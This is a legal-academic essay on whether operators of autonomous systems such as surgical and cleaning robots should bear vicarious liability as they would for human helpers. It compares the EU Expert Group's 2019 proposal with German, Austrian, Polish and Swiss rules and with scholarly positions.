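# Vicarious liability for autonomous systems on the model of liability for human auxiliaries

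## The 2019 proposal and the rules on human helpers that it extends

Vicarious liability is one person's liability for harm caused by another who was acting for them. The person acting is the auxiliary, and the person they act for is the principal. For example, a hospital is the principal of a surgeon it employs. If the surgeon carelessly cuts too deep and injures a patient, the patient will usually seek compensation from the hospital, and most European legal systems have some rule under which the hospital may have to pay.

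Suppose the hospital then replaces the surgeon with a robot, an autonomous system whose exact movements neither its maker nor the hospital fixes in advance. The robot makes the same cut. The hospital had bought a suitable machine, maintained it and supervised it, and the patient cannot show that anyone was careless. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that the hospital should be liable for the robot as it would have been for the surgeon. How much this protects the patient depends on national rules on liability for human helpers, which differ widely.

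### Contract, tort and fault

The patient may have a claim in contract, because the hospital promised proper treatment and did not deliver it. The patient may also have a claim in tort, the law that compensates people for harm without requiring a contract. Many countries allow both claims, though some, such as France, do not. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no contract with anyone involved and can claim only in tort.

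In medical cases both claims usually depend on fault, which means intentional wrongdoing or failure to take the care that the law requires. Christiane Wendehorst explains in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that a loss stays with the person who suffered it unless there is sufficient justification for shifting it, usually the wrongdoer's intent or negligence. Strict liability does not depend on the liable person's own fault. It is justified because that person exposed others to a risk while controlling and profiting from it. From the nineteenth century onwards, European legislators introduced strict liability for trains, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear energy.

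Vicarious liability does not fit neatly into either fault liability or strict liability. Some legal systems class it as strict because the hospital can be liable even if its managers did everything right. Others reserve that term for dangerous objects and activities, and treat vicarious liability as a kind of fault liability in which the auxiliary's fault is attributed to the principal. The classification makes little difference for a human surgeon but matters more for a robot, because the fault-based view requires the auxiliary to be at fault.

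The reasons for holding principals liable resemble those for strict liability. In the legal systems most generous to victims, it is enough for liability that the auxiliary acted under the principal's direction and for the principal's benefit. A hospital, for example, chooses who operates and it collects the fee. It is also better placed than the patient to prevent mistakes and insure against them.

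### The rules for human helpers

Under Article 430 of the Polish Civil Code, as the Expert Group summarised it, a principal is strictly liable for a subordinate's culpable conduct. For example, a patient injured by a hospital's surgeon must prove that the surgeon was careless, but the hospital cannot avoid liability by showing that it hired carefully. Article 429 makes a principal liable for a helper's unlawful conduct, culpable or not, unless the principal chose the helper carefully or chose a professional.

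German tort law gives the principal a similar defence. Under § 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, a person who deploys another to perform a task is liable for damage that the other unlawfully inflicts on a third party in carrying it out. The victim need not prove that the auxiliary was at fault. But the principal is not liable if it proves that it took proper care in selecting the auxiliary and in providing any equipment or management it was required to provide, or if the damage would have occurred even with such care. In substance, the principal is liable for its own failure to take care, which the court presumes until the principal disproves it.

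Austrian tort law starts from an even narrower rule. Under § 1315 of the Austrian Civil Code (the Allgemeines bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or ABGB), principals are liable only if they use an unfit person, or knowingly use a dangerous one, to handle their affairs. A competent surgeon with a good record who makes one bad mistake is neither unfit nor dangerous, so on this rule alone the patient has no tort claim against the hospital.

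Under § 278 BGB, the German rule for contracts, by contrast, someone who owes an obligation is responsible for the fault of the people they use to perform it, to the same extent as for their own. Proof of careful selection is no defence. The rule applies only if an obligation already exists between the victim and the principal and the auxiliary was at fault. A hospital cannot easily contract out of this liability, because § 309 BGB invalidates standard terms that exclude liability for bodily injury negligently caused by someone it uses to perform the contract.

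The auxiliary under § 278 need not be an employee. In a 1921 case summarised in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a table of German decisions, a building owner had a plumber remove gas pipes, and a workman failed to plug one. The tenant on the floor above died and his wife fell ill. The owner was not personally at fault, because he had chosen a specialist and had no duty to supervise him. He was still liable for the plumber's negligence because he owed every tenant a duty not to injure them through work on the premises.

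A hospital case published in 1951 shows how much the two German rules can differ. A man with ingrowing toenails went to a city hospital, where the chief doctor injected a local anaesthetic. Nobody told him to lie down. While the doctor stood at the door talking to his chauffeur, the patient fainted, fell from a settee and injured his neck, which left him with severe stiffness and loss of function in both arms. The BGH, Germany's highest civil court, found the doctor negligent and held the city liable for the patient's lost earnings under § 278.

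Damages for pain and suffering were then available only in tort. The city avoided tort liability under § 831 because the doctor had served it for twenty years without any fault that the patient could name, and the operating sister had worked for nine years without criticism. The doctor alone therefore owed these damages. The German legislature has since repealed § 847, which provided for such damages only in tort, and made them available in contract claims as well, but the defence in § 831 remains.

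Under the contractual rule, a hospital's liability for its helpers depends on what the hospital has undertaken to do. In a case the BGH decided in 1952, an assistant doctor had failed to follow the prescribed safety procedures and had given a private patient blood from a donor who turned out to have syphilis. The hospital argued that it owed this patient only bed and board, since he had a separate contract with a senior doctor. The court rejected this argument because a patient expects a hospital to provide the treatment that its staff usually give with its equipment, and the hospital charges for it. The assistant was therefore performing the hospital's own obligation. On that reasoning, a hospital that offers and bills for robotic surgery owes the patient careful surgery, though it is a separate question whether the robot can count as the helper who performs it.

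German courts have also extended contract law to victims who had no contract. In a 1911 case recorded by the University of Texas School of Law, a shop assistant pulled aside two rolls of linoleum, which fell on a shopper and her child. The shopper had not bought any linoleum, but the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, held that preparing a purchase already created duties of care. It applied § 278 and thought it unjust to leave her with § 831 alone. The Expert Group describes a related German and Austrian device, contracts that protect third parties, as a workaround for deficiencies in tort law.

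### The group and its mandate

The European Commission set up the group in March 2018 and divided it into two formations. According to Wendehorst, who was a member, stakeholders largely dominated the one that dealt with the Product Liability Directive, the 1985 European law on defective products. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had a broader task, consisted mainly of academics, and was the only one to publish an official report. Its sixteen members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied uses such as autonomous cars, drones and autonomous healthcare applications. Their report appeared on 21 November 2019, according to the legal news site Inside Privacy.

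The Commission had asked whether existing liability rules were adequate for new technologies and limited the recommendations to liability outside contract. The report was not binding, and its title page describes the group as independent and the views as those of the authors alone. However, Wendehorst notes that the Commission drew on it for its own February 2020 report on the safety and liability implications of AI and robotics.

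The limit on the mandate helps to explain why the experts' passages on vicarious liability cite § 831 BGB, § 1315 ABGB and the two Polish articles but not § 278 BGB. That section became central in the German academic debate, where writers argue that courts could apply it by analogy to machines, a similar case that its wording does not cover.

### From functional equivalence to finding 18

The proposal rests on what the experts call functional equivalence, the principle that victims should not be worse off because a machine did what a person would otherwise have done. The general statement of this principle, in Finding 3(b), is that existing law may fail to respond coherently when victims of new digital technologies receive less compensation than victims "in a functionally equivalent situation involving human conduct and conventional technology".

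The principle guided the law of electronic commerce before the AI debate began. The experts apply it to producers as well as helpers. They argue that digital content now does much of what physical goods did when the Product Liability Directive was drafted, so a producer should also be liable for damage from defective digital content.

Finding 18 applies when autonomous technology causes harm while being used in a way functionally equivalent to employing a human auxiliary. The operator's liability should then "correspond to the otherwise existing vicarious liability regime" for human auxiliaries. The operator is the person who controls the risk of using the technology and benefits from its use. The experts would have each country extend its own law on auxiliaries to machines, by legislation or by analogy, rather than apply a common European rule.

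The experts argue that a principal who delegates a task to a machine benefits as much as one who delegates it to a human helper. Since a principal may be liable for a human helper's wrongdoing, using a machine instead should not remove that liability. Otherwise a hospital could escape a legal risk by replacing its surgeons with machines, while its patients faced the same danger with fewer rights. The experts add that Roman law might support this argument, since it made owners answer for wrongs committed by slaves, whom it treated as property.

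The group called this policy argument "quite convincing", and it is convincing as an argument for equal treatment. But it does not show that any particular level of liability is right. Each country would be as strict or lenient with operators as it already is with principals.

That limit matters for the experts' main example, Illustration 12. A hospital uses an AI-driven surgical robot and complies with all possible duties of care, but the robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen and harms a patient. The experts conclude that the hospital should be liable "in any case" under finding 18. That conclusion seems right under a rule like Article 430 of the Polish code, provided that the malfunction counts as equivalent to a surgeon's culpable mistake. In finding 19, the experts discuss how to judge a machine's performance.

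The conclusion does not follow under § 831 BGB. A hospital that had taken every care in choosing and supervising a human surgeon would not be liable in tort, so under equal treatment it would not be liable for the robot either. Under § 1315 ABGB, it would be liable only if the robot was the counterpart of a helper who was unfit or whom the hospital knew to be dangerous. Otherwise, the patient in either country would need a contractual rule such as § 278 BGB, or a new statute. Illustration 3, an earlier version of the example, is more careful because the experts assume that national law would make the hospital liable for a human doctor's comparable misconduct. They object only that the hospital would not be liable to the robot's patient.

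### Strict liability, duties of care and legal personality

The experts meant finding 18 to fill gaps alongside their other proposals. The most demanding of these is strict liability for the operator, in findings 9 to 12. It covers technology that operates in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. The experts had in mind objects of a certain weight moving at a certain speed among people who never agreed to the risk, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. They doubted that strict liability suits stationary surgical robots, which work in a confined space around a few people whom a contract already protects. A patient operated on by such a robot may therefore have no strict liability claim, which makes vicarious liability more important.

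Under finding 16, operators would also owe their own duties of care to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. An operator that breaches these duties is liable under ordinary fault rules. For example, a retailer that keeps flying delivery drones in a foreseeable storm is at fault for not grounding them, whether or not it is also strictly liable for the drones. Illustration 12 assumes no such breach, so the patient there has to rely on finding 18.

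In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a different solution, a form of "electronic personality" for robots. The experts rejected it for liability purposes in finding 8. Compensation requires assets, so somebody would have to fund the robot or pay its insurance premiums, and if the money ran short, victims would pursue the people behind it anyway. The experts also thought that harm from even fully autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks attributable to existing persons or companies.

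Finding 18 therefore puts the machine in the auxiliary's place without making it a person who can be sued, so the equivalence is incomplete. The man who fell from the settee could recover from the doctor even though he could not recover from the city. A patient injured by a robot cannot sue the robot. If the hospital is not liable, the patient can still look to the manufacturer, but the Product Liability Directive of 1985 made manufacturers liable only for defective products, and the malfunction in Illustration 3 is unrelated to the robot's condition when it was shipped.

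## The case for treating an autonomous system as a contractual helper

Under the Expert Group's Finding 18, each country would extend its own law on auxiliaries to machines. In German contract law, that means § 278 BGB, under which a principal cannot escape liability by proving that it chose its helper carefully. But the section covers only "persons" whom the principal uses to perform its obligation, so a court could apply it to a robot only by analogy. Philipp Hacker argued for that analogy in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), a year before the Expert Group reported.

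### A cleaner, a vacuum cleaner and a robot

Hacker imagines a flat owner who pays a firm to clean once a week. The firm sends a robot that can find its way through unfamiliar rooms. Its neural network, a program that has learned from examples instead of following written rules, uses sensor data to detect obstacles and work out what needs cleaning. The owner keeps a €500 vase on a table whose base is shaped like the trunk and branches of a tree. The network mistakes the table for a tree further away, so the robot bumps into it and the vase breaks. Nobody could have foreseen this specific error.

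If a human cleaner had knocked the table over, the firm would owe the owner €500. Bumping into a plainly visible table is careless, and under § 278 the firm is liable for its cleaner's carelessness as if it were its own.

Suppose instead that she works carefully, but her vacuum cleaner, which has never given any trouble, explodes and destroys the vase. The firm must choose its equipment with care and have it serviced, but it does not have to keep checking it for hidden defects. On the prevailing view in Germany, the firm is not liable, and the vase's owner must claim against the manufacturer.

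The robot does the cleaner's work but is also equipment. If the law treats it as a cleaner, the firm pays. If the law treats it as equipment, a firm that chose and serviced it properly does not pay, and the owner has to pursue the manufacturer over a defect that may be hard to prove. Hacker thinks the law must choose one of these treatments when deciding whether the firm is liable.

### Which machines count as helpers

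Hacker decides whether to treat a system as a helper by asking what kind of risk led to the damage. He distinguishes personnel risk, the risk that staff will make bad decisions of their own, from product risk, the risk that equipment is badly made. Section 278 places personnel risk on the principal, while product liability law places product risk mainly on the manufacturer. In Hacker's view, a machine creates personnel risk once it can act independently and adapt to new situations in ways that nobody can predict in detail.

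Hacker sorts machines by their degree of autonomy. A fully autonomous system needs no human supervision in the situation at hand, and its actions depend on internal states that change as it learns. The household cleaning robots of 2018 moved around flats unsupervised but followed fixed instructions, so Hacker classes them as automated and treats them like ordinary vacuum cleaners. Some philosophers require an autonomous person to choose their own goals, but Hacker does not require this of a system, because unpredictable actions are enough to create the relevant risk.

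A weakly autonomous system needs constant guidance and checking, mainly because its training data did not prepare it for rare or new situations. A firm that uses such a system has not really handed over any decisions to it. If something goes wrong, the court should ask whether the human supervisor was careless, and § 278 already covers the supervisor.

Systems of medium autonomy are the difficult cases. Hacker would apply § 278 by analogy if a human can still intervene but is expected to do so only at isolated points, so that the machine does most of the risky work alone. He would not apply it to a machine that is still being tested if its human attendant has to correct it in many critical situations.

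Liability also depends on what caused the particular damage. If a fully autonomous robot explodes because somebody soldered it badly, the case is the same as that of the vacuum cleaner. But the vase broke because a learning system misjudged a distance, so the firm is liable. Such a misjudgment might also count as a design defect. Hacker accepts that the manufacturer may then be liable too, but he does not think this releases the firm.

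These distinctions would exclude many machines that people call robots. Christian Katzenmeier, in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens* (2024), describes the da Vinci surgical system as merely automated, in contrast to the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which performed keyhole surgery without human help in 2022. Under Hacker's test, a hospital might be liable for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot as it would be for a surgeon, but liability for da Vinci would depend on whether the surgeon at the controls was careless.

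### Why the principal should pay

The Expert Group argued that a principal who delegates to a machine benefits as much as one who delegates to a person. Hacker finds benefit too imprecise a reason on its own. Where cleaning firms compete, robots make cleaning cheaper, so a flat owner who hires one of these firms benefits too.

His main reason is that the firm can usually control its robot better than the customer can, even though it cannot control it fully, just as it cannot fully control its staff. In economic terms, the firm is the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. It can have the robot's behaviour audited regularly and have the cost of accidents included in the reward function, the score that some systems learn to maximise, so that the robot learns to avoid expensive accidents. The firm already owes its customers careful selection, and liability gives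 it a reason to take further precautions whenever they cost less than the damage they prevent.

This argument works well against the customer but less well against the manufacturer. Hacker himself writes that the manufacturer is best able overall to control the risk while it develops and calibrates the model, and that the user has only limited means of doing so. A small firm that rents its robots probably cannot change the reward function.

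The firm's liability therefore needs a further reason, and Hacker finds one in the contract. The owner chose to deal with the cleaning firm and may know nothing about the manufacturer. If the owner has to sue the manufacturer instead, the costs of enforcing the claim and the risk of the defendant's insolvency change. Section 278 is meant to spare creditors this change of defendant. This reason holds even where the manufacturer could have prevented the accident more easily. But it applies only in contract, since a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot did not choose whom to deal with.

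### Delegation as the source of the risk

Melinda Lohmann and Theresa Preßler, in *Die Rechtsfigur des Erfüllungsgehilfen im digitalen Zeitalter* (2021), defend the same analogy but do not grade machines. They think "personnel risk" is the wrong name, because the risk comes from delegating. When a care home delegates a task, it brings into the contract a third party whom the resident does not know, did not choose and cannot control or assess. The home can anticipate what might go wrong and take precautions. The same is true if the third party is a care robot, so the home should be liable for it in the same way.

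They also argue that § 278 does not require the helper to be capable of fault. The contract binds only the principal. A cleaner who breaks the vase has no contract with the flat owner, so strictly speaking she cannot be at fault for breaching one. The section attributes her conduct to the firm, and the court then measures that conduct against the care the firm owed. Lohmann and Preßler call this a fault "sui generis" (of its own kind).

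Courts have traditionally judged a helper's work by imagining that the principal had done it. Lohmann and Preßler quote the legal scholar Tobias Tröger, who observed that this suits a farrier whose journeyman shoes a horse but explains little when a municipal hospital has its doctors transplant a heart. Lohmann and Preßler would instead ask whether the work met the standard promised in the contract. For example, if a resident falls because a care robot left her alone for a moment, the care home is liable only if proper care required constant supervision.

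Swiss law gives this reading some support. Under Article 101 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, someone who has an auxiliary perform an obligation must compensate the other party for the damage the auxiliary causes. The article does not mention the auxiliary's fault. Its predecessor in the code of 1883 did, and the drafters of § 278 relied on that predecessor. When the Swiss legislature revised the rule, it dropped the reference to fault without explaining why. The jurist Andreas von Tuhr predicted in 1921 that the courts would treat the change as a drafting error and return to the old rule.

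Swiss courts and scholars ask whether the principal would have been to blame if it had acted as the auxiliary did. A Swiss court therefore makes much the same comparison as a German one, although only the German text mentions fault. The Swiss approach shows that a rule on contractual helpers can work without a finding that the helper was at fault, but not that German courts must read the word "fault" in § 278 so loosely.

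To apply § 278 BGB by analogy, Lohmann and Preßler must also show that the statute has a gap contrary to the legislature's plan. They infer this plan from the contrast with § 831 BGB, the tort rule that excuses a principal who selected and supervised its helper properly. In contract, the legislature decided that good organisation should not be enough to excuse the principal. If § 278 does not cover machines, however, the duty of a care home that uses robots shrinks from providing care to organising the robots' use carefully. The contractual claim then becomes about as weak as the tort claim the legislature wanted to improve on.

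Concern about the practical gap extends beyond those who favour the analogy. A working group of German justice ministries, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, saw no need for general strict liability for autonomous systems. But it conceded that the more independently a system acts, the harder it is to find a careless act by the operator, and it could not rule out that some victims would have no claim against the operator.

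Lohmann and Preßler would prefer the legislature to settle the matter. They propose a new sentence in § 278 that would apply the rule correspondingly whenever a debtor uses a "technical application" to perform an obligation, and a similar addition to Article 101. They mean the phrase to cover simple machines as well as advanced AI, which avoids arguments about whether a robot has medium or full autonomy. But the line between a simple aid and a machine that has taken over a task remains unclear. They say that simple aids involve no delegation, and that whether a machine has taken over a task depends on the circumstances and must be judged afterwards. A preprogrammed cleaning robot, which fails Hacker's test, might therefore pass theirs, but a firm that wanted insurance could not be sure in advance.

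### Persons and tools

The word "persons" in § 278 is the most obvious obstacle. Hanisch, a German writer on liability for automation, wrote in 2010 that a cleaning robot is undoubtedly a thing and therefore cannot be a helper. Lohmann and Preßler agree that the section does not apply directly, because all its "persons" have legal capacity, the ability to hold rights and owe duties, and an AI system does not. This is true even of the partnerships it covers that are neither human beings nor legal persons in the technical sense. They reach the same result under Article 101, which mentions household members and employees as examples.

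This settles only what the wording covers, and analogy is meant for cases outside it. Lohmann and Preßler add that the drafters of § 278 were concerned with the debtor's promise to perform, not with whether the helper was human. Hacker likewise thinks a machine's lack of legal personality is irrelevant, because what matters is that the principal no longer makes the decisions.

Other critics accept that analogy is possible in principle but say that machines are tools, for which § 278 has never made anyone liable. The Swiss scholar Karl Spiro, in a 1984 book on liability for contractual helpers, and Manfred Wolf, in a 1989 article on failures of automatic machines, favoured extending the rule to ordinary machines that fail in ways the principal could not detect. On that view, the cleaning firm would probably have to pay for the vase that the vacuum cleaner destroyed. Lohmann and Preßler credit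 Spiro with a strong influence on the German debate, but most German writers did not follow him. Hacker also cites a decision, reported in 1971, in which the BGH refused to hold the state liable for a defective traffic light.

Hacker leaves the majority's rule for tools in place but argues that a machine stops being a mere tool when it makes decisions that its user would otherwise have left to an employee. Lohmann and Preßler reply that the objection is circular. A robot is physically a thing, but the dispute is about whether the law should treat it as one when it performs a contract.

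In Switzerland, the objection is based on legislative history. Widmer Lüchinger and Wiegand, in a leading commentary on the Swiss code, argue that the legislature knew about machines and still imposed liability only for persons, so there is no gap to fill for ordinary machines. They accept a gap for technology that the legislature could not have considered, such as robots and self-learning algorithms. Lohmann and Preßler respond that knowing about machines is different from considering them as helpers, and they find no sign in the records that the legislature considered them as helpers. Both sides agree that there is a gap for learning systems.

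### Fault

Section 278 makes the principal responsible for the helper's fault, and many German writers conclude that a machine has no fault to attribute to the principal. As Hacker reconstructs their reasoning, a trained system selects the action that its mathematical function ranks highest. It cannot be distracted or carelessly pass over a better available action. At most, its programmer can be blamed for training it badly.

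Hacker replies in part that human beings may not be so different. Scholars disagree about whether people could ever have acted otherwise than they did, and some prominent criminal lawyers think the law assumes this ability without proof. The law could make a similar assumption about machines. This reply is weak by itself, since the law may have reasons for treating people as responsible that do not apply to robots.

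Hacker's argument from the purpose of the fault requirement is stronger. He thinks the requirement exists to limit the harm for which the principal must pay, not to punish the principal, who has done nothing wrong. A different test can impose a similar limit. Hacker would ask whether a human who caused the same damage in the same situation would typically have been at fault. Under this test, the cleaning firm must pay for the vase.

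Autonomous systems can usefully be compared with human helpers who are incapable of fault, for instance because of a mental disorder. Hacker reports that the prevailing view among scholars is that the principal is still liable for such helpers. Lohmann and Preßler agree, because otherwise a principal who could not have noticed the incapacity would go free and the creditor would bear the loss. But the Bavarian Supreme Court in 1970 and the Düsseldorf Court of Appeal in 1995 took the opposite view, and a court that followed them would have little reason to hold principals liable for robots.

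Katzenmeier rejects the analogy mainly because, he argues, a finding of negligence always includes a subjective element that a machine cannot satisfy, even though German law judges negligence by an objective standard. Hacker admits that his approach drops this element, but he considers the loss acceptable because the element already plays only a marginal role in private law and is hard to prove even for people. They disagree about how much of the ordinary concept of fault § 278 requires, and the wording of the section does not answer that.

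### Legal capacity

Some critics argue that treating a machine as a helper would implicitly give it legal capacity, a decision so fundamental that only the legislature can make it. Lohmann and Preßler answer that an analogy extends a rule to a similar but not identical case. The court would hold the firm responsible for the robot as it would for a cleaner, without deciding that the robot can own property or be sued. Section 278 imposes no liability on the helper in any case, because its purpose is to keep the original debtor responsible, not to add a second one.

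Lohmann and Preßler add that German courts have gone further before. In 2005 the BGH recognised that an association of apartment owners had partial legal capacity, although no statute expressly said so, and the legislature did not object. They argue that if courts may do that, courts may certainly take the smaller step of an analogy. The precedent is less helpful than it seems, because the BGH said it was carrying out the legislature's expressed will, and nobody has identified a comparable will for software. The narrower reply, that the analogy grants no capacity, does not depend on the precedent.

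Gunther Teubner also supports treating autonomous systems as contractual helpers, but he argues for it differently. Under the proposal in his 2018 article, as Katzenmeier summarises it, users of digital systems would have no privilege over employers of people. Anna Beckers and Teubner make this part of a larger scheme in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024). They argue that an algorithm becomes an actor when people in practice deal with it as an assistant that acts for somebody else, not because of its technical properties, and that the law should follow that practice.

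Beckers and Teubner complain that lawyers give the same software a different status in different fields. Private law already allows software agents to conclude contracts that bind the companies using them, but most lawyers describe the software as a tool when it causes damage. They want one consistent status for contract formation, contractual liability and tort. They link liability for algorithmic helpers to partial legal capacity, meaning capacity for particular functions only. This is much less than the electronic personality that the European Parliament had in mind, and they criticise proposals to make the software itself liable. They limit the helper model to individual systems that decide autonomously, such as a program giving investment advice. They propose other forms of liability for close collaborations between people and AI, and for networks of interconnected systems.

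Teubner's approach, partial legal capacity, has a clear advantage over a bare analogy because it supplies a legal subject whose conduct the court can attribute to the principal. Critics such as Stefan Klingbeil say that § 278 cannot work without one. But partial legal capacity is harder for a court to establish. Lohmann and Preßler point out that a local court hearing the first robot case could draw an analogy by finding that two situations are alike, whereas so far the BGH has been the court to confer partial capacity. The local court would also have to justify that capacity from § 278 itself, which takes at least as much argument as the analogy. This route is harder still in Switzerland, where the law has not adopted partial legal capacity. In the vase example, the firm pays €500 under either approach.

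German lawyers debated these questions in September 2022 at the 73rd Deutscher Juristentag, a congress that issues recommendations on law reform. *Beschlüsse des 73. Deutschen Juristentags* (Betriebs-Berater, 2022) reports that Gerhard Wagner, who chaired the civil law section, called its resolutions "astonishingly progressive" by the standards of the congress. Katzenmeier cites resolution 8 alongside the writers who favour the analogy to § 278, and resolutions 9 to 11 in support of treating autonomous systems as helpers in tort. He accepts only the extension in tort, where the helper's own fault is not required. He concludes that in contract a doctor is liable for their own mistakes in using AI but not for the system's mistakes. By the same reasoning, a careful cleaning firm would not be liable to the flat owner under the contract.

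## The case for placing liability elsewhere

Katzenmeier would extend only the tort rule, § 831 BGB, to machines. Gerhard Wagner examined this route in 2020 and saw much in its favour, because a firm that replaced its staff with robots would gain no liability advantage over a firm that kept them. Yet he concluded that extending § 831 to machines would rarely help victims, because the user of a machine can easily avoid liability by proving that it took due care.

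### The hospital robot under three rules

To prove due care over a surgeon, a hospital needs evidence about a person, such as the doctor's long record in the settee case. For a robot, it mostly needs paperwork that probably existed before the accident: a safety certificate, a service log and a record of software updates. Applying the same rule to both might therefore still leave the robot's patient worse off than the surgeon's, contrary to functional equivalence.

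Courts could respond by demanding more of the hospital, such as following failure reports from other hospitals and withdrawing the robot after a near miss. But the Expert Group's finding 16 would impose similar duties on operators directly. Section 831 would mainly add a reversed burden of proof, so that the patient would not have to discover what the hospital had neglected. This helps if the hospital kept poor records, but not in Illustration 12, where the hospital has complied with every duty.

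The outcome of that example depends on which national rule the robot inherits:

| Rule on helpers | Can a careful hospital escape liability? | Result for the robot's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution without the principal's own fault, as in Article 430 of the Polish code | No | The hospital pays if the malfunction counts as the equivalent of a surgeon's culpable mistake |
| § 831 BGB, in tort | Yes, by proving careful selection and supervision | The hospital does not pay |
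| § 278 BGB, in contract | No | The hospital pays if the court accepts the analogy and finds a counterpart to fault |

The second row contradicts the Expert Group's statement that the hospital is liable "in any case". The defence in § 831 remains even if one reads the phrase more charitably, as meaning that the hospital is liable whether or not strict liability also applies.

The alternative is to treat finding 18 as a minimum standard that overrides the defence in national law. Germany would then keep the defence for hospitals that employ surgeons and abolish it for hospitals that use robots. That might be a good rule, but it would need a justification other than equal treatment.

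### Beyond equal treatment

Bertolini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, accepts functional equivalence as a minimum but thinks lawmakers should aim higher. Engineers try to make new systems outperform existing ones, and he sees no reason for lawmakers to be less ambitious. Victims had trouble proving fault and causation long before machines acted autonomously. Some countries have already dropped fault in particular fields, as France did for road accidents in 1985. Solutions that work for new technologies could later improve the general law.

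This is a serious objection to finding 18, because a country that copies its rules on human helpers also copies their faults. Bertolini also worries that national differences divide the European market. The user of a care robot might face extensive tort liability in Poland and very little in Austria. He would prefer European regulations, which apply directly in every member state.

A single European rule for robots would remove the difference between a Polish robot and an Austrian one, but it would create a difference between an Austrian robot and the Austrian employee working beside it. The Expert Group's proposal would treat robots and employees alike within each country and leave differences between countries, which firms already deal with for their employees.

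Bertolini also rejects the experts' use of "significant harm" to decide which technologies deserve strict liability. The experts judge significance by how frequent and severe the harm is likely to be, but they give no figures for either, and there is often too little data on new technologies to estimate them. Bertolini doubts that a program for medical diagnosis is necessarily less risky than a driverless car. He also thinks the size of the harm is a poor guide to the right rule, since people with large losses already have good reason to sue, while people with small losses often give up.

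The experts' other reason for doubting that surgical robots need strict liability is the patient's contract. Bertolini's criticism does not apply to this reason, which is strong in countries with a rule like § 278.

He proposes what he calls a risk-management approach. The party best able to control and manage a risk would be strictly liable, and the victim would have one obvious defendant to sue first. Lawmakers would choose that party separately for drones, industrial robots, medical systems and so on. They would consider whether victims can afford to sue, how socially useful the technology is and what incentives the existing law creates. For some kinds of system, he would even leave open a limited legal personality like a company's, an option the Expert Group ruled out.

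The approach has the advantage of naming a defendant in advance. Its weakness is delay, because somebody has to identify each new class of machine, study it and legislate, and the general law applies in the meantime. A rule on helpers is cruder, but a court could apply it to a kind of robot that no legislator had considered.

### Operators and producers

Strict liability for operators would solve the problem in Illustration 12, because careful selection would no longer be a defence. It would also give the hospital a reason to consider how often it uses the robot. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, ask which rules would lead each party in the AI value chain to reduce the cost of accidents. In the economic theory they draw on, a fault rule encourages the hospital to take the care that courts require. But patients bear the cost of the accidents that happen anyway,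 so the hospital has no financial reason to use the robot less often. Under strict liability, the hospital would pay for those accidents too.

Article 430 and § 278 can have a similar effect for accidents that resemble a surgeon's mistake, but § 831 cannot, because a careful hospital pays nothing under it.

The German scholar Herbert Zech adds that strict liability can be a sensible way to steer technology when knowledge about it is still limited. A regulator who wants to prescribe precautions must know which ones work. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the damage if its precautions fail, and so has a reason to find out which ones work.

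How much an operator can do with its knowledge of the risks depends on the machine. A hospital that uses a robot decides which patients it treats, who supervises it and when it stops. The hospital can also insure itself and spread the premiums across its fees. But, as Hacker conceded, the producer controls the risk better. It can collect failure reports from every hospital that uses the robot, correct all the failures with one update and include the cost of accidents in the price.

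Victims, however, may find the producer harder to sue, because product liability law requires them to show a defect and a causal link to their injury. Bertolini found that cases under the 1985 Product Liability Directive mostly concerned simple products such as raw materials, or pharmaceuticals, where the stakes are high. In his example, a sensor fault makes an autonomous car bump into the one in front. Proving the defect would cost more than repairing the resulting dented bumper and scratches.

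He expects such cases to become common as machines take over tasks and claims about defective products replace claims against careless people. This prediction supports the helper model more than one would expect from Bertolini's general argument. If the car belongs to a taxi company, treating it as the company's driver keeps the claim against the company and avoids the search for a defect.

A drawback of the helper model is that the company that pays may then want to recover the money from the producer. Li and colleagues recall that consumers harmed by a defective product could once claim only against the seller, who then had to pursue the next firm up the supply chain. These successive claims were slow and expensive, and direct claims against producers were meant to end them. Under vicarious liability the patient could still sue the producer, so the old system would not return entirely.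 But a hospital that paid first and could not prove a defect would have to absorb the loss. A large hospital can insure against that more easily than a cleaning firm with three rented robots.

The choice between operator and producer is also not always clear. The Expert Group counted as operators both the hospital and a "back-end operator", such as a company that runs the software remotely, and placed strict liability on whichever had more control. A manufacturer that also runs the robot's software may therefore be liable as both producer and operator. Bertolini complains that the experts did not explain clearly how these forms of liability interact. Finding 18 could add another defendant, so it would need a rule on who pays first.

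### Control over the machine

Another objection is that employers may lack the control over AI that vicarious liability presupposes. In American law, for example, an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling agents may not work on AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. A company can offer an employee a bonus, check their work and dismiss them, but an AI agent may make decisions that nobody can interpret, too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to follow.

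The reply is that employers do not fully control people either. No manager guides a surgeon's hand during an operation. In the 1921 case, the landlord whose plumber left a gas pipe open was liable even though he had no duty to supervise the work. The control that matters legally is the power to assign the task, set its conditions and stop it, and a hospital has that power over a robot.

This argument is a good answer to the claim that lack of control should excuse the hospital altogether, but it is weaker on prevention. A hospital can retrain a careless surgeon. If it cannot influence how often its robot errs, however, making it liable will compensate patients and perhaps persuade it to buy a different robot, but will not improve the one it has. That favours giving the hospital a right of recourse against the producer rather than immunity.

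Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe systems whose behaviour is partly random, changes as people use them and adapts to new contexts. When a person works with such a system, it may be impossible to say which of them produced a particular result. They also propose "functional equivalence", but they mean that the law should treat human and AI contributions alike when nobody can separate them. For accidents, they would replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors.

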